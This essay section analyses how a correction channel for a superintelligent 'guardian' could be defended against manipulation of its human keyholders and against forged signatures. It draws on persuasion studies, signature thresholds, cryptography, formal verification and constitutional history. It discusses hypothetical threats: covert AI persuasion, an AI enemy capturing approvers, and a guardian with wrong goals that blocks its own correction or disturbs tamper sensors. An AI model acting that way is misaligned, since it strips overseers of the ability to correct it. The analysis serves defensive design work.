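*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well current AI persuades ordinary people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

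The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

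The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing against some users' existing views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

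Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. That is too little to distinguish from zero on a yes-or-no measure, though a finer scale detected a slight effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The covert chatbot had few chances to raise basic income, mentioning it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject come up. Users who had more conversations that mentioned it were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. The covert chatbot's users also rated it as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

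Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's impressive results in persuasion experiments have not carried over to the real world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems, but he finds no evidence that they are changing minds outside studies.

This is reassuring about elections, but less so about keyholders. The covert chatbot failed mainly because its users wanted to talk about something else. Keyholders are more like the people in the open conversation. They are supposed to discuss the virus ban and have to read what petitioners send them, so an enemy could raise the subject directly. Opinion polls also would not detect an attack on seven people.

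Keyholders would presumably be better informed than people in a survey, but that may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The closest evidence on officials is *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017), which gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as other people to common errors. The framing of a risk strongly affected their choices. They preferred whichever policy was presented as the status quo, and they were more inclined than citizens to persist with a failing course after investing in it. An attacker could exploit this persistence in keyholders who have already approved two pieces of a plan and are considering the third.

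The two persuasion experiments show that an AI system far short of superintelligence can beat the best human persuaders available, at least in text. Neither tested a superintelligence that had chosen a few officials and studied them for years. The AI systems in the experiments could not bribe anyone, threaten a family, forge a clinical trial or impersonate a trusted colleague. The participants had little at stake and no staff to check what they were told. The results therefore set no upper or lower limit on what an attacker could do to a well-protected keyholder.

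### Why a better persuader might keep winning

Wei Dai, who imagined the man in the fortress being argued out of his goals, thinks AIs can learn to manipulate people more easily than to protect them from manipulation. An AI can practise manipulating people and easily check whether each attempt worked. Training it to protect them is harder, because nobody knows how to specify the difference between manipulation and useful information. A keyholder could avoid manipulation by refusing all contact with the outside world, but she would also miss useful information, such as the news about the dying children.

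Dai also compared people to image-recognition software, which can do well on ordinary pictures but fail on one that somebody has altered very slightly. Human judgement may likewise be sensible only in a small range of familiar situations. A researcher replied that people, unlike the software, can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation. Dai agreed that intuition and careful reasoning can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction, as the success of cults suggests. He doubted that this safeguard would withstand an attacker much more capable than a human.

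Dai suggests in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a full defence may require people to solve metaphilosophy, the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad, which could take decades. His list of neglected problems, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, includes AI attacks on human minds and the danger that the power AI gives people will corrupt their values. The people who approve changes would face both dangers.

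Dai gives a good reason to expect attackers to improve faster than defenders, but keyholders only have to decide a limited number of proposals and can refuse any they don't understand, so they don't need to recognise every bad argument about every subject. Refusing protects them well against a man who needs their approval for a plague, but it leaves the over-broad ban in place whenever the doctors' case is hard to follow.

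### How many signatures

Suppose that an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each of nine keyholders, and that success with one makes success with another no more likely. A captured keyholder approves bad changes and blocks good ones. The chance that the enemy captures exactly *j* of them is the number of ways to choose *j* people from nine, multiplied by 0.1 to the power *j* and by 0.9 to the power 9 − *j*. Adding up the relevant cases gives the chance of each kind of failure:

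| Approvals required | Captures needed to pass a bad change | Chance | Captures needed to block a good change | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.006% | 4 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.0003% | 3 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.000008% | 2 | 22.5% |
| 9 | 9 | 0.0000001% | 1 | 61.3% |

Raising the requirement from five signatures to seven makes hostile approval about 300 times less likely but blocking about 60 times more likely. This may be worthwhile, because a hostile amendment could hand over the guardian permanently, while doctors whose petition fails can try again after some of the keyholders have retired. The trade-off is worse if the guardian has the wrong goals, because it only needs amendments to be blocked to keep those goals.

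The tiny numbers in the table depend on the captures being independent. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single message captures all nine keyholders at once, as the false screen did at Bybit. The chance of hostile approval under the seven-signature rule then rises from 0.0003 per cent to about 1 per cent, more than 3,000 times as high. Requiring more signatures now barely reduces that chance, which is 1.09 per cent with five required and still 1 per cent with nine. It still makes blocking more likely, with the chance rising from 1.09 per cent when five signatures are required to 6.2 per cent when seven are.

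A message of this kind may be plausible. Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that tailoring an AI's message to each person, or letting people converse with the AI, made it much more persuasive than one generic message. An attacker who sent the same report to all nine keyholders might therefore lose very little persuasive power.

Small risks also accumulate. If the enemy gets a fresh 0.0003 per cent chance every year, the chance of at least one hostile approval within a million years is about 95 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance every year, it passes 50 per cent after 69 years. (The risk might instead fall over time, as it can for a government that becomes more secure with each term.)

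Shared approval can make capture more likely if the attacker is good enough. If a superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of capturing any given keyholder, it has a 95 per cent chance of capturing at least seven of the nine, so a single keyholder would be slightly safer. Requiring seven signatures is safer than relying on one keyholder only while the chance of capturing each one is below about 84 per cent.

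The enemy also doesn't need to control anyone completely. Suppose each keyholder is honest but, if left alone, has a 40 per cent chance of approving a cleverly disguised amendment. The chance that at least seven approve it is 2.5 per cent. If persuasion adds 1 point to each keyholder's chance, as the covert chatbot did to public support, the chance of seven approvals rises to 2.9 per cent. If it adds 21 points, as the open conversation did, that chance rises to 25 per cent. Keyholders are not survey participants, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how a moderate effect on individuals can become a large effect on a vote.

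### Warnings and delays

The easiest defence is to warn the keyholders. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this brief warning cut the change in people's beliefs by about half. If it also halved the 21-point shift among the keyholders, the chance of seven approvals would fall from 25 per cent to just under 10 per cent. But warned keyholders may also discount the doctors' honest report, which would make a good amendment harder to pass.

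A waiting period gives persuasion time to wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the keyholders had to vote again ten months after the first vote, and the 21-point shift faded in the same proportion, it would fall to about 3 points. The chance of seven approvals at the second vote would then be 3.8 per cent. The delay would also give people time to rerun a suspicious trial, or to notice that the petitioner didn't exist.

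The attacker can use the delay too. It could wait until the day before the second vote and start again, or spend all ten months talking with the keyholders. The experiments did not test whether repeated open conversations sustain or compound the effect. The delay reduces the risk of hasty approval, but it also slows every honest amendment, however urgent. Children with the inherited disease would go untreated for another ten months, and a guardian with the wrong goals would be protected from correction for just as long.

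Keyholders could also limit how much anyone may say to them and how fast. This would remove the advantage Hackenburg and his co-authors observed, because their AI did no better than a coached debater when it had to write like one. But coached debaters are very persuasive, and the case for a complicated medical exemption may not fit in a few short messages.

### Publishing the reasons

If keyholders must publish their reasons for every amendment before it takes effect, outsiders can look for mistakes and may well find some that the keyholders missed. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion depended more on the number of checkable claims than on how many were accurate, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up. (The correlation between false claims and the feeling of having heard lies was only 0.05.) A keyholder who trusts her own sense of whether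 someone is being honest is therefore at risk of being misled. A thousand outsiders with different expertise could check the claims one at a time.

The order should publish what the keyholders hear as well as what they conclude. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly and watching for a change. The order could also record every conversation between a keyholder and an AI, and let auditors look for arguments that only some keyholders heard. A complete public record would also make it easier to recognise the March, June and September amendments as parts of one plan.

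Open records create risks, however. The enemy would learn which arguments had worked on which keyholder. It could also persuade the public, and angry voters could then pressure keyholders who might have resisted the argument itself. Some reasons are too dangerous to publish, because a full explanation of why one virus is harmless might tell a reader how to make a harmful one.

Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily make officials think better, either. Politicians have expert advisers, regularly evaluate programmes and can lose office for bad decisions. *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, Good Authority's account of the study of politicians, observes that none of this seems to stop them from making the same errors as everyone else. Publication is most useful if someone other than the keyholders can act on what it reveals, for instance by forcing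 a second vote.

### Nine different people

Diversity among keyholders is meant to reduce the chance that one message captures them all. They could come from different countries, professions and religions, live far apart, and get their information from separate sources.

Suppose the nine keyholders form three groups of three, each with its own staff and its own laboratories to check evidence. No message can capture everyone, but each group has an independent 1 per cent chance of being captured by a message written for it. Each keyholder still has a 10 per cent chance of being captured individually. Under the seven-signature rule, the chance of hostile approval drops about eightyfold, from about 1 per cent to 0.012 per cent. The chance of blocking rises from 6.2 to 8.1 per cent, because an enemy who captures a single group can now stop any amendment.

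Honest disagreement would also block some good amendments. A doctor, a priest and a general may have trouble agreeing on an amendment about altering human cells even if nobody is manipulating them. The more the approvers' values differ, the fewer good amendments will get seven signatures.

Different backgrounds may also give less protection than they appear to. Hackenburg and his co-authors divided their participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and the AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. The AI could adapt its conversation to each person, so the same words may not have worked on everyone, but the result gives little reason to hope that some kind of person is naturally immune. Separate sources of evidence probably matter more than a variety of people, since signers at Bybit with quite different personalities would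 still have seen the same false screen.

### Advisers who can keep up

Buterin proposed giving each important decision-maker a loyal AI to examine what a cleverer AI was saying. Some evidence suggests this could work. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against. But later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies.

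So a keyholder might have to hear an adviser argue against each amendment for an hour before she could sign it. The founders could require the adviser to tell the truth, though they couldn't impose the same rule on the enemy's AI. A truthful adviser can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. Dai adds that even a loyal AI sincerely trying to help may come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing, because it searches for whatever its user will find compelling.

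The advisers could also bring back the danger of a single failure. Suppose that good advice cuts the chance of capturing each keyholder from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but that all nine use the same AI model, and an enemy has a 1 per cent chance of capturing them all by subverting it. The chance of blocking under the seven-signature rule falls from 5.3 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, but the chance of hostile approval rises from 0.0003 per cent to 1 per cent.

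Nine advisers from nine developers would be safer if they had different faults, but models that learned from much the same data may share a weakness. The guardian should not supply any of the advisers, since a guardian with the wrong goals would then be advising on its own correction. The advisers must also be able to understand the enemy's argument. *AGI and Lock-in* suggested that an institution might have to ban any AI better than its own for this reason, and keyholders whose advisers are weaker than their opponent's would be relying on such a ban.

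### Easier to stop than to change

An order can require fewer signatures to stop the guardian than to change its goals. Suppose any three keyholders can stop it, while an amendment still needs seven. To prevent a stop, an enemy must capture at least seven keyholders, leaving fewer than three free, and the chance of that is 0.0003 per cent. This is a strong defence against a guardian that obstructs correction, because the guardian would have to deceive nearly all the keyholders to stay on. A mistaken stop is also easier to undo than a mistaken goal, provided the order survives while the guardian is stopped.

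But an enemy who wants to cause a stop has to capture only three keyholders, and has a 5.3 per cent chance of doing so. If those keyholders switched the guardian off, someone who wanted a plague would not have to change the virus ban.

It may also be easier to frighten people into stopping something than to persuade them to approve it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but that the AI's attempts to make people more confident failed. But the AI that Costello and colleagues tested could both raise and lower belief in a conspiracy. If doubt is easier to create, its effect will depend on what the keyholders doubt. Doubts about an amendment keep the virus ban in place, while doubts about the guardian might lead three anxious people to stop it. Sheffer and colleagues' finding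 that politicians favour the status quo suggests that keyholders would hesitate in both cases, even when the guardian should be stopped.

The founders could limit the damage by making a stop partial and temporary. For example, three keyholders could suspend the guardian's power to act on its own judgement, while simple machines kept checking gene-synthesis orders against a list of known plagues. The suspension would end after 30 days unless five keyholders renewed it. An enemy would have a 5.3 per cent chance of capturing enough keyholders to cause the first stop, but a 0.09 per cent chance of capturing enough to force a renewal. It would have the same 0.09 per cent chance of blocking a renewal that honest keyholders wanted.

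Thirty days is a short time to find out what is wrong with a superintelligence, especially if it has been hiding the fault. In that time, someone who has already made a plague that isn't on the list may be able to release it.

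## Whether software and cryptography can hold against a superintelligence

Rules about seven signatures and 30-day suspensions protect people only if nobody can forge the signatures or rewrite the software that counts them. Keyholders may always be open to persuasion, but this part of the correction channel depends partly on mathematics, which limits even a superintelligence. For example, a superintelligence could not find two even numbers with an odd sum, because none exist.

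### Limits on any attacker

A superintelligence cannot find a counterexample to a proven theorem, because none exists. One useful proof concerns split keys. Suppose the founders want any seven of the nine keyholders to be able to unlock the guardian's rules, but no group of six. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to do this with school algebra.

It is easiest to see with two keyholders instead of seven. The founders draw a straight line on a graph, and the key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Each keyholder gets one point on the line. Any two points fix the line and reveal the key, but a single point is useless, because a line through it can cross the axis at any height. To require seven keyholders, the founders use a curve that takes seven points to fix (a polynomial of degree six). A thief with six points knows no more about the key than a thief with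 none, however much computing power the thief has. (For this to be exactly true, the arithmetic has to wrap around, as it does on a clock.)

The proof doesn't cover everything that happens to the key. Whoever draws the curve could keep a copy of the key, and any machine that combines seven points to recover the key will hold all of it. Cryptographers can avoid the second problem by having each keyholder compute part of a signature, so the whole key never exists in one place. But the signature is then secure only if some mathematical problem is hard to solve.

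The computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised a simple digital signature in the 1970s. For every binary digit of an amendment, the keyholder picks two secret random numbers, one for 0 and one for 1. She puts each number through a one-way function and publishes the results. To sign, she reveals the secret number that matches each digit, and the guardian checks it against the published results. A forger who wants to change even one digit needs a secret that the keyholder hasn't revealed, and can get it only by running the function backwards. Each set of secrets works for only one message, so the keyholder needs a new set for each amendment, which is manageable if the guardian receives only a few a year.

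Cryptographers can prove that anyone who forges such a signature can also reverse the function, but they assume that reversing it is infeasible. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, the cryptographer Westerbaan (2023) wrote that they design systems in the hope that breaking them takes at least a certain amount of effort, and that they have misjudged that effort before. But he added that a much faster way to break them may not exist, in which case "even future AI won't make a difference".

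If each secret is 256 bits long and the one-way function has no weakness, an attacker can only guess. A machine making a billion billion guesses a second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try every possible secret. A quantum computer taking as many steps a second would need about 8 trillion years, and provably no quantum method can search blindly any faster. But nobody has proved that an attacker has to search blindly when facing a real one-way function.

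The founders could do without this assumption. Suppose the guardian and a keyholder share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*. She writes her amendment as a number *m* and attaches a tag, which is the remainder when *a* × *m* + *b* is divided by a large prime *p*. An enemy who sees one amendment and its tag has exactly a 1 in *p* chance of forging a valid tag for a different amendment. Even for a sixteen-letter amendment, *p* must be large enough that this chance is less than 1 in 3 × 10^38. But each pair of secret numbers can be used for only one amendment, and because the guardian also knows them, it could fake an approval without anyone else being able to tell.

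### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to extend this kind of guarantee from keys to everything a dangerous AI might use. They start from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. For example, Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker only 300 lines long. People can therefore use a proof without trusting the AI that found it, as long as that AI did not write the checker.

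In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, hardware runs only software that carries a proof that it obeys a formal specification. Devices such as drones and DNA synthesis machines contain "provable contracts", secure chips that check a rule before the device acts. A terrorist trying to release an engineered virus would then have to get past the design software, the computers that run it, the synthesis machine and the drones, each of which would require a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce these rules because they expect AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail small groups of people.

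They also describe "provable meta-contracts", which control how people may change the other contracts, for instance by setting a voting procedure. A meta-contract is a correction channel whose rules are proven to hold. In the virus case, engineers might prove that the guardian's software never alters the ban without seven valid signatures and a completed waiting period, and that the text it adopts is exactly the text the keyholders signed. A hostile superintelligence could then find no way around those conditions in the software.

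Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they infer from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may well find it.

The existence of a way past a cryptographic lock is weaker evidence than it seems that an AI may well find it. If a lock opens with a digital signature, a forgery always exists, because a signature is only a string of digits that an attacker could type by luck. Nobody can therefore prove that such a lock is impossible to open without the key. Cryptographers instead try to prove that an attacker with limited computing power has a negligible chance of opening it, provided that some mathematical problem is hard. A good lock can therefore keep attackers out in practice without the absolute proof that Tegmark and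 Omohundro ask for.

Their forecast about AI and proofs has held up well. In 2023, verifying even a small operating system took enormous effort, and they hoped that AI would soon do such work quickly and on a large scale. By October 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of new results in computer science. In one of these, models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether a formula in *n* true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every assignment of values takes up to 2^*n* attempts, and the hypothesis was that any method needs exponential time in the worst case.

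People still had to check exactly which statement the computer had verified. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared OpenAI's paper with the statement in Lean, the proof checker's language. He found that the Lean statement expressed the intended result correctly but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The difference did no harm in this case, but a similar gap in a guardian's specification could let through an amendment that its designers thought they had ruled out.

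### What a proof about software leaves open

A proof about software establishes what the software will compute, but the software's effects on the world also depend on physics, the machine that runs it and the people nearby. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain design faults, but not a defective transistor or a torn parachute.

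The same difficulty affects Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA machine. Engineers could prove that it never makes a sequence on a list of known plagues, but to prove that it never makes anything dangerous, they would have to predict what every possible sequence does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple cell, and a body has tens of trillions of much more complicated ones. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares such proposals to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. AI may shorten that time, but the founders of an order would need the results before they relied on the machine.

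Tegmark's own demonstration, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, was much more modest. A neural network had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and a formal proof then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones it had never been given. Unlike "protect people from plagues", addition has an exact definition.

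Goertzel, who proposed the AI Nanny, doubted that a proof could cover even the physical part. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his warning that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". An attacker may not need new physics, because a proof that treats a chip as a pattern of ones and zeros leaves out the chip's heat, its power use and everything else an attacker might observe or disturb.

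These objections weaken the case for a provably safe guardian more than the case for a provably secure correction channel. The channel only has to count signatures, measure a delay and copy a text, all tasks that mathematics can describe well. It doesn't have to predict how an amended virus ban would affect anybody's health. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this could replace work on making AI itself safe.

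The channel would still depend on several assumptions. The specification can require seven keys, but it can't guarantee that the right people are using them. Bybit's wallet followed its rules when three deceived people signed. A proof about a chip's design doesn't apply if the factory built a slightly different chip. Even a perfect gate only delivers the new text to the guardian, and nobody has proved that a superintelligence would be corrigible enough to obey it.

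Protection against tampering can also help the wrong party. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest devices that erase their keys when sensors detect an intruder, and acknowledge that an attacker could use this to disable a device. A guardian that wanted to keep the virus ban could disturb the sensors each time the doctors came close to seven signatures, without having to steal the keys to its own rules.

### What AI did to cryptography in 2026

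In the second half of 2026, AI systems began to test the hardness assumptions. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had greatly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a quantum-resistant signature standard. They also improved an attack on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

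The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The estimate for the largest version fell by much more, from 2^288 to 2^182, but the attack is still far from practical. A large safety margin protected the bigger versions from a mistake that nobody had noticed. The model took about 60 hours to develop and verify the result.

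Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, then attacked RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that they found ways to forge signatures made with old 1024-bit keys, and to factor such keys, with less computation. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against these methods.

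The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had no such practical effect. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, notes that Anthropic's method beats exhaustive search only for problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's method is an exhaustive search on any problem that could fit in a computer's memory. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that the result also doesn't show that every problem with easily checked answers is easy to solve, a finding that would ruin most cryptography. Still, computer scientists had relied on the false hypothesis since 1999.

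On 30 November, Anthropic published results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several new cryptographic standards depend on the difficulty of finding certain points in such a grid. These standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make them more efficient but give an attacker something to exploit.

The main result was a quantum attack on some structured lattices that runs in quasi-polynomial time. Suppose an old attack takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes *n* to the power log₂ *n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the number of steps in the old attack by 2^256, but in the new one by only 2^17. Enlarging the lattice would therefore add much less security than its designers expected.

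The real attack requires far more computation than this simplified formula suggests. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards that use structured lattices. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break their smallest versions. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the saving from a larger *n* doesn't apply to them directly. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will threaten practical systems.

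Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on them, and no better attack that an ordinary computer could run against any mainstream lattice system. The panel considered this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the findings do not break lattice-based cryptography.

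Two days later, the NSA and two other American agencies made a more worrying announcement. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use", though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. (The agencies call today's leading models "Super Intelligence", a much looser use of the term than Bostrom's.) In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed", but they did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

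These cryptographic schemes had never been as strong as people believed, and the companies found out only because their models were good enough at mathematics. Two companies found out separately, which suggests that others could too, and an enemy who did would have good reason to keep it secret. But the results don't show that every scheme will fail. AI attacked several kinds of cryptography in 2026, and there is now better evidence that some of them are secure. A superintelligence would be a much harder test. It can't find a fast solution to a problem that has none, but people may be unable to tell in advance which problems those are.

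### Getting around the lock

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to take over the computers that use it. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested this kind of skill on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. The network has strong security controls, and its builders did not plant any route for an attacker to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run.

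The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Its 12 successes imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent, but only under the same conditions. A guardian's network would differ because it would have defenders, including the guardian itself.

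The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, so a tester who had used only that model might have concluded that the network was secure. This is a good argument for proof, because a proof about a program, unlike a test, also covers attackers that nobody has built yet.

It is also a reason to keep the program small. A company network contains thousands of programs and accounts, and nobody has proved much about most of them. The gate that counts the keyholders' signatures could be short enough to verify completely and could run on a machine that does nothing else. But the keyholders would still read petitions, talk to advisers and store clinical trial records on ordinary computers. An attacker who controls those computers can change what the keyholders believe they are approving without touching the gate.

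### Replacing the lock

A guardian may have to last for centuries, and its founders can't be sure that any particular signature scheme will stay secure that long. If they make the scheme permanent and it is broken, an enemy can forge signatures and nobody can replace the scheme, so the founders get both the lock-in and the subversion they feared. They therefore need a way to replace it. But whoever controls the replacement can install a scheme of their own, which makes the procedure as valuable to an enemy as the guardian's goals.

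The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems whose owners can quickly replace any one scheme. Suppose that each scheme has a 20 per cent chance of failing in any century, that failures are independent, and that a hybrid requires a valid signature under both of its schemes. An enemy's chances of being able to forge an amendment within a thousand years would be:

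| Arrangement | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One scheme, never replaced | 89% |
| Two schemes, never replaced | 80% |
| Two schemes, both replaced every century | 34% |
| The same, with a 1% risk of capture at each replacement | 39% |
| The same, with a 15% risk of capture at each replacement | 85% |

With these invented figures, planned replacement is better than a permanent pair if the enemy's chance of capturing each replacement is below about 12 per cent. Above that, the founders would do better to keep the permanent pair.

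A hybrid also makes an orderly repair possible. If one of its two signature schemes fails, honest keyholders can still sign an order for a new scheme under both, while an enemy can forge only the broken scheme's signature. The keyholders must finish the repair before the second scheme fails, and the guardian must stop accepting the old scheme alone, or the new one adds nothing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in its guidance to operators of classified networks, similarly tells them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods.

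However, two schemes may not fail independently even if they rest on unrelated mathematics. AI systems made progress against HAWK, RSA and structured lattices within about four months because they had become much better at mathematics in general. A superintelligence might break both schemes in a hybrid in the same week.

The keyholders may also never learn that a scheme has failed. Replacing schemes on a fixed timetable removes a secretly broken one without anybody having to discover the break. But each new scheme has survived fewer attempts to break it than the one it replaces. The founders could reduce the risk of relying on a less-tested scheme by adding it alongside the old ones and retiring an old one only after the new one has withstood decades of attack.

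Replacing encryption in an emergency is more dangerous than replacing it on a schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. That schedule is fast for a company, but it would be slow if an attacker were already inside. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the American government would not say which encryption was weak, and that the experts who could explain were keeping quiet. Officials had a reason for secrecy, since the details might help attackers. But people who have to replace their encryption without knowing what is wrong with it can't judge whether the replacement is better.

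An enemy could exploit this by persuading the keyholders that a sound scheme had failed and hurrying them into adopting one that it already knew how to break. To check a reported flaw, the keyholders could create a test key, choose a message and challenge whoever reported the flaw to forge a signature on it. A successful forgery would prove that the flaw exists without revealing the method. But many warnings, including the one about structured lattices, concern attacks that nobody can yet carry out, and for those the keyholders would have to rely on experts or machine-checked proofs.

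If every signature scheme failed at once, the guardian could no longer use signatures to tell the keyholders from an impostor. The keyholders would have to travel to the guardian's hardware and install new keys by hand, perhaps at several sites on the same day. The founders would have to build in this physical access beforehand and guard it constantly, because an enemy who couldn't break the signatures could try to use it too.

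## How constitutions and blockchain systems have guarded their own amendment

A constitution's amendment procedure is a correction channel, and people have guarded such channels against each other for centuries, though nobody has yet had to guard one against a superintelligence. Some blockchain systems also have to guard against hostile changes to their software, which can bring their authors tens of millions of dollars in a few seconds.

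### Thresholds and elections

Most countries make it harder to amend the constitution than to pass an ordinary law. The most common threshold is two-thirds of the legislature, according to *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014). Many countries also require several bodies to agree. In the United States, Congress usually proposes an amendment by a two-thirds vote of each house, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify it.

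Norway adds a delay. Members submit an amendment to one parliament, which publishes it, and a later parliament votes on it after a general election. Anyone who captures the first parliament must therefore keep control through an election in which voters can read the proposal. The doctors in the virus case might also have to wait years for that election.

Norwegians have still corrected a great deal. By 2014 they had amended their 1814 constitution 316 times, in 67 different years. They extended the vote from property owners and civil servants to nearly all adults. In 1851 they lifted the founders' ban on Jews entering the kingdom, after 37 years.

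### How long constitutions last

Norway's record is very unusual. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 constitutional systems that independent states had adopted since 1789. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19 per cent were expected to last 50 years. (Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, put the halfway point at 19 years.) If the yearly risk were constant and half ended by age 18, about 15 per cent would last 50 years, so constitutions seem to become only slightly safer with age.

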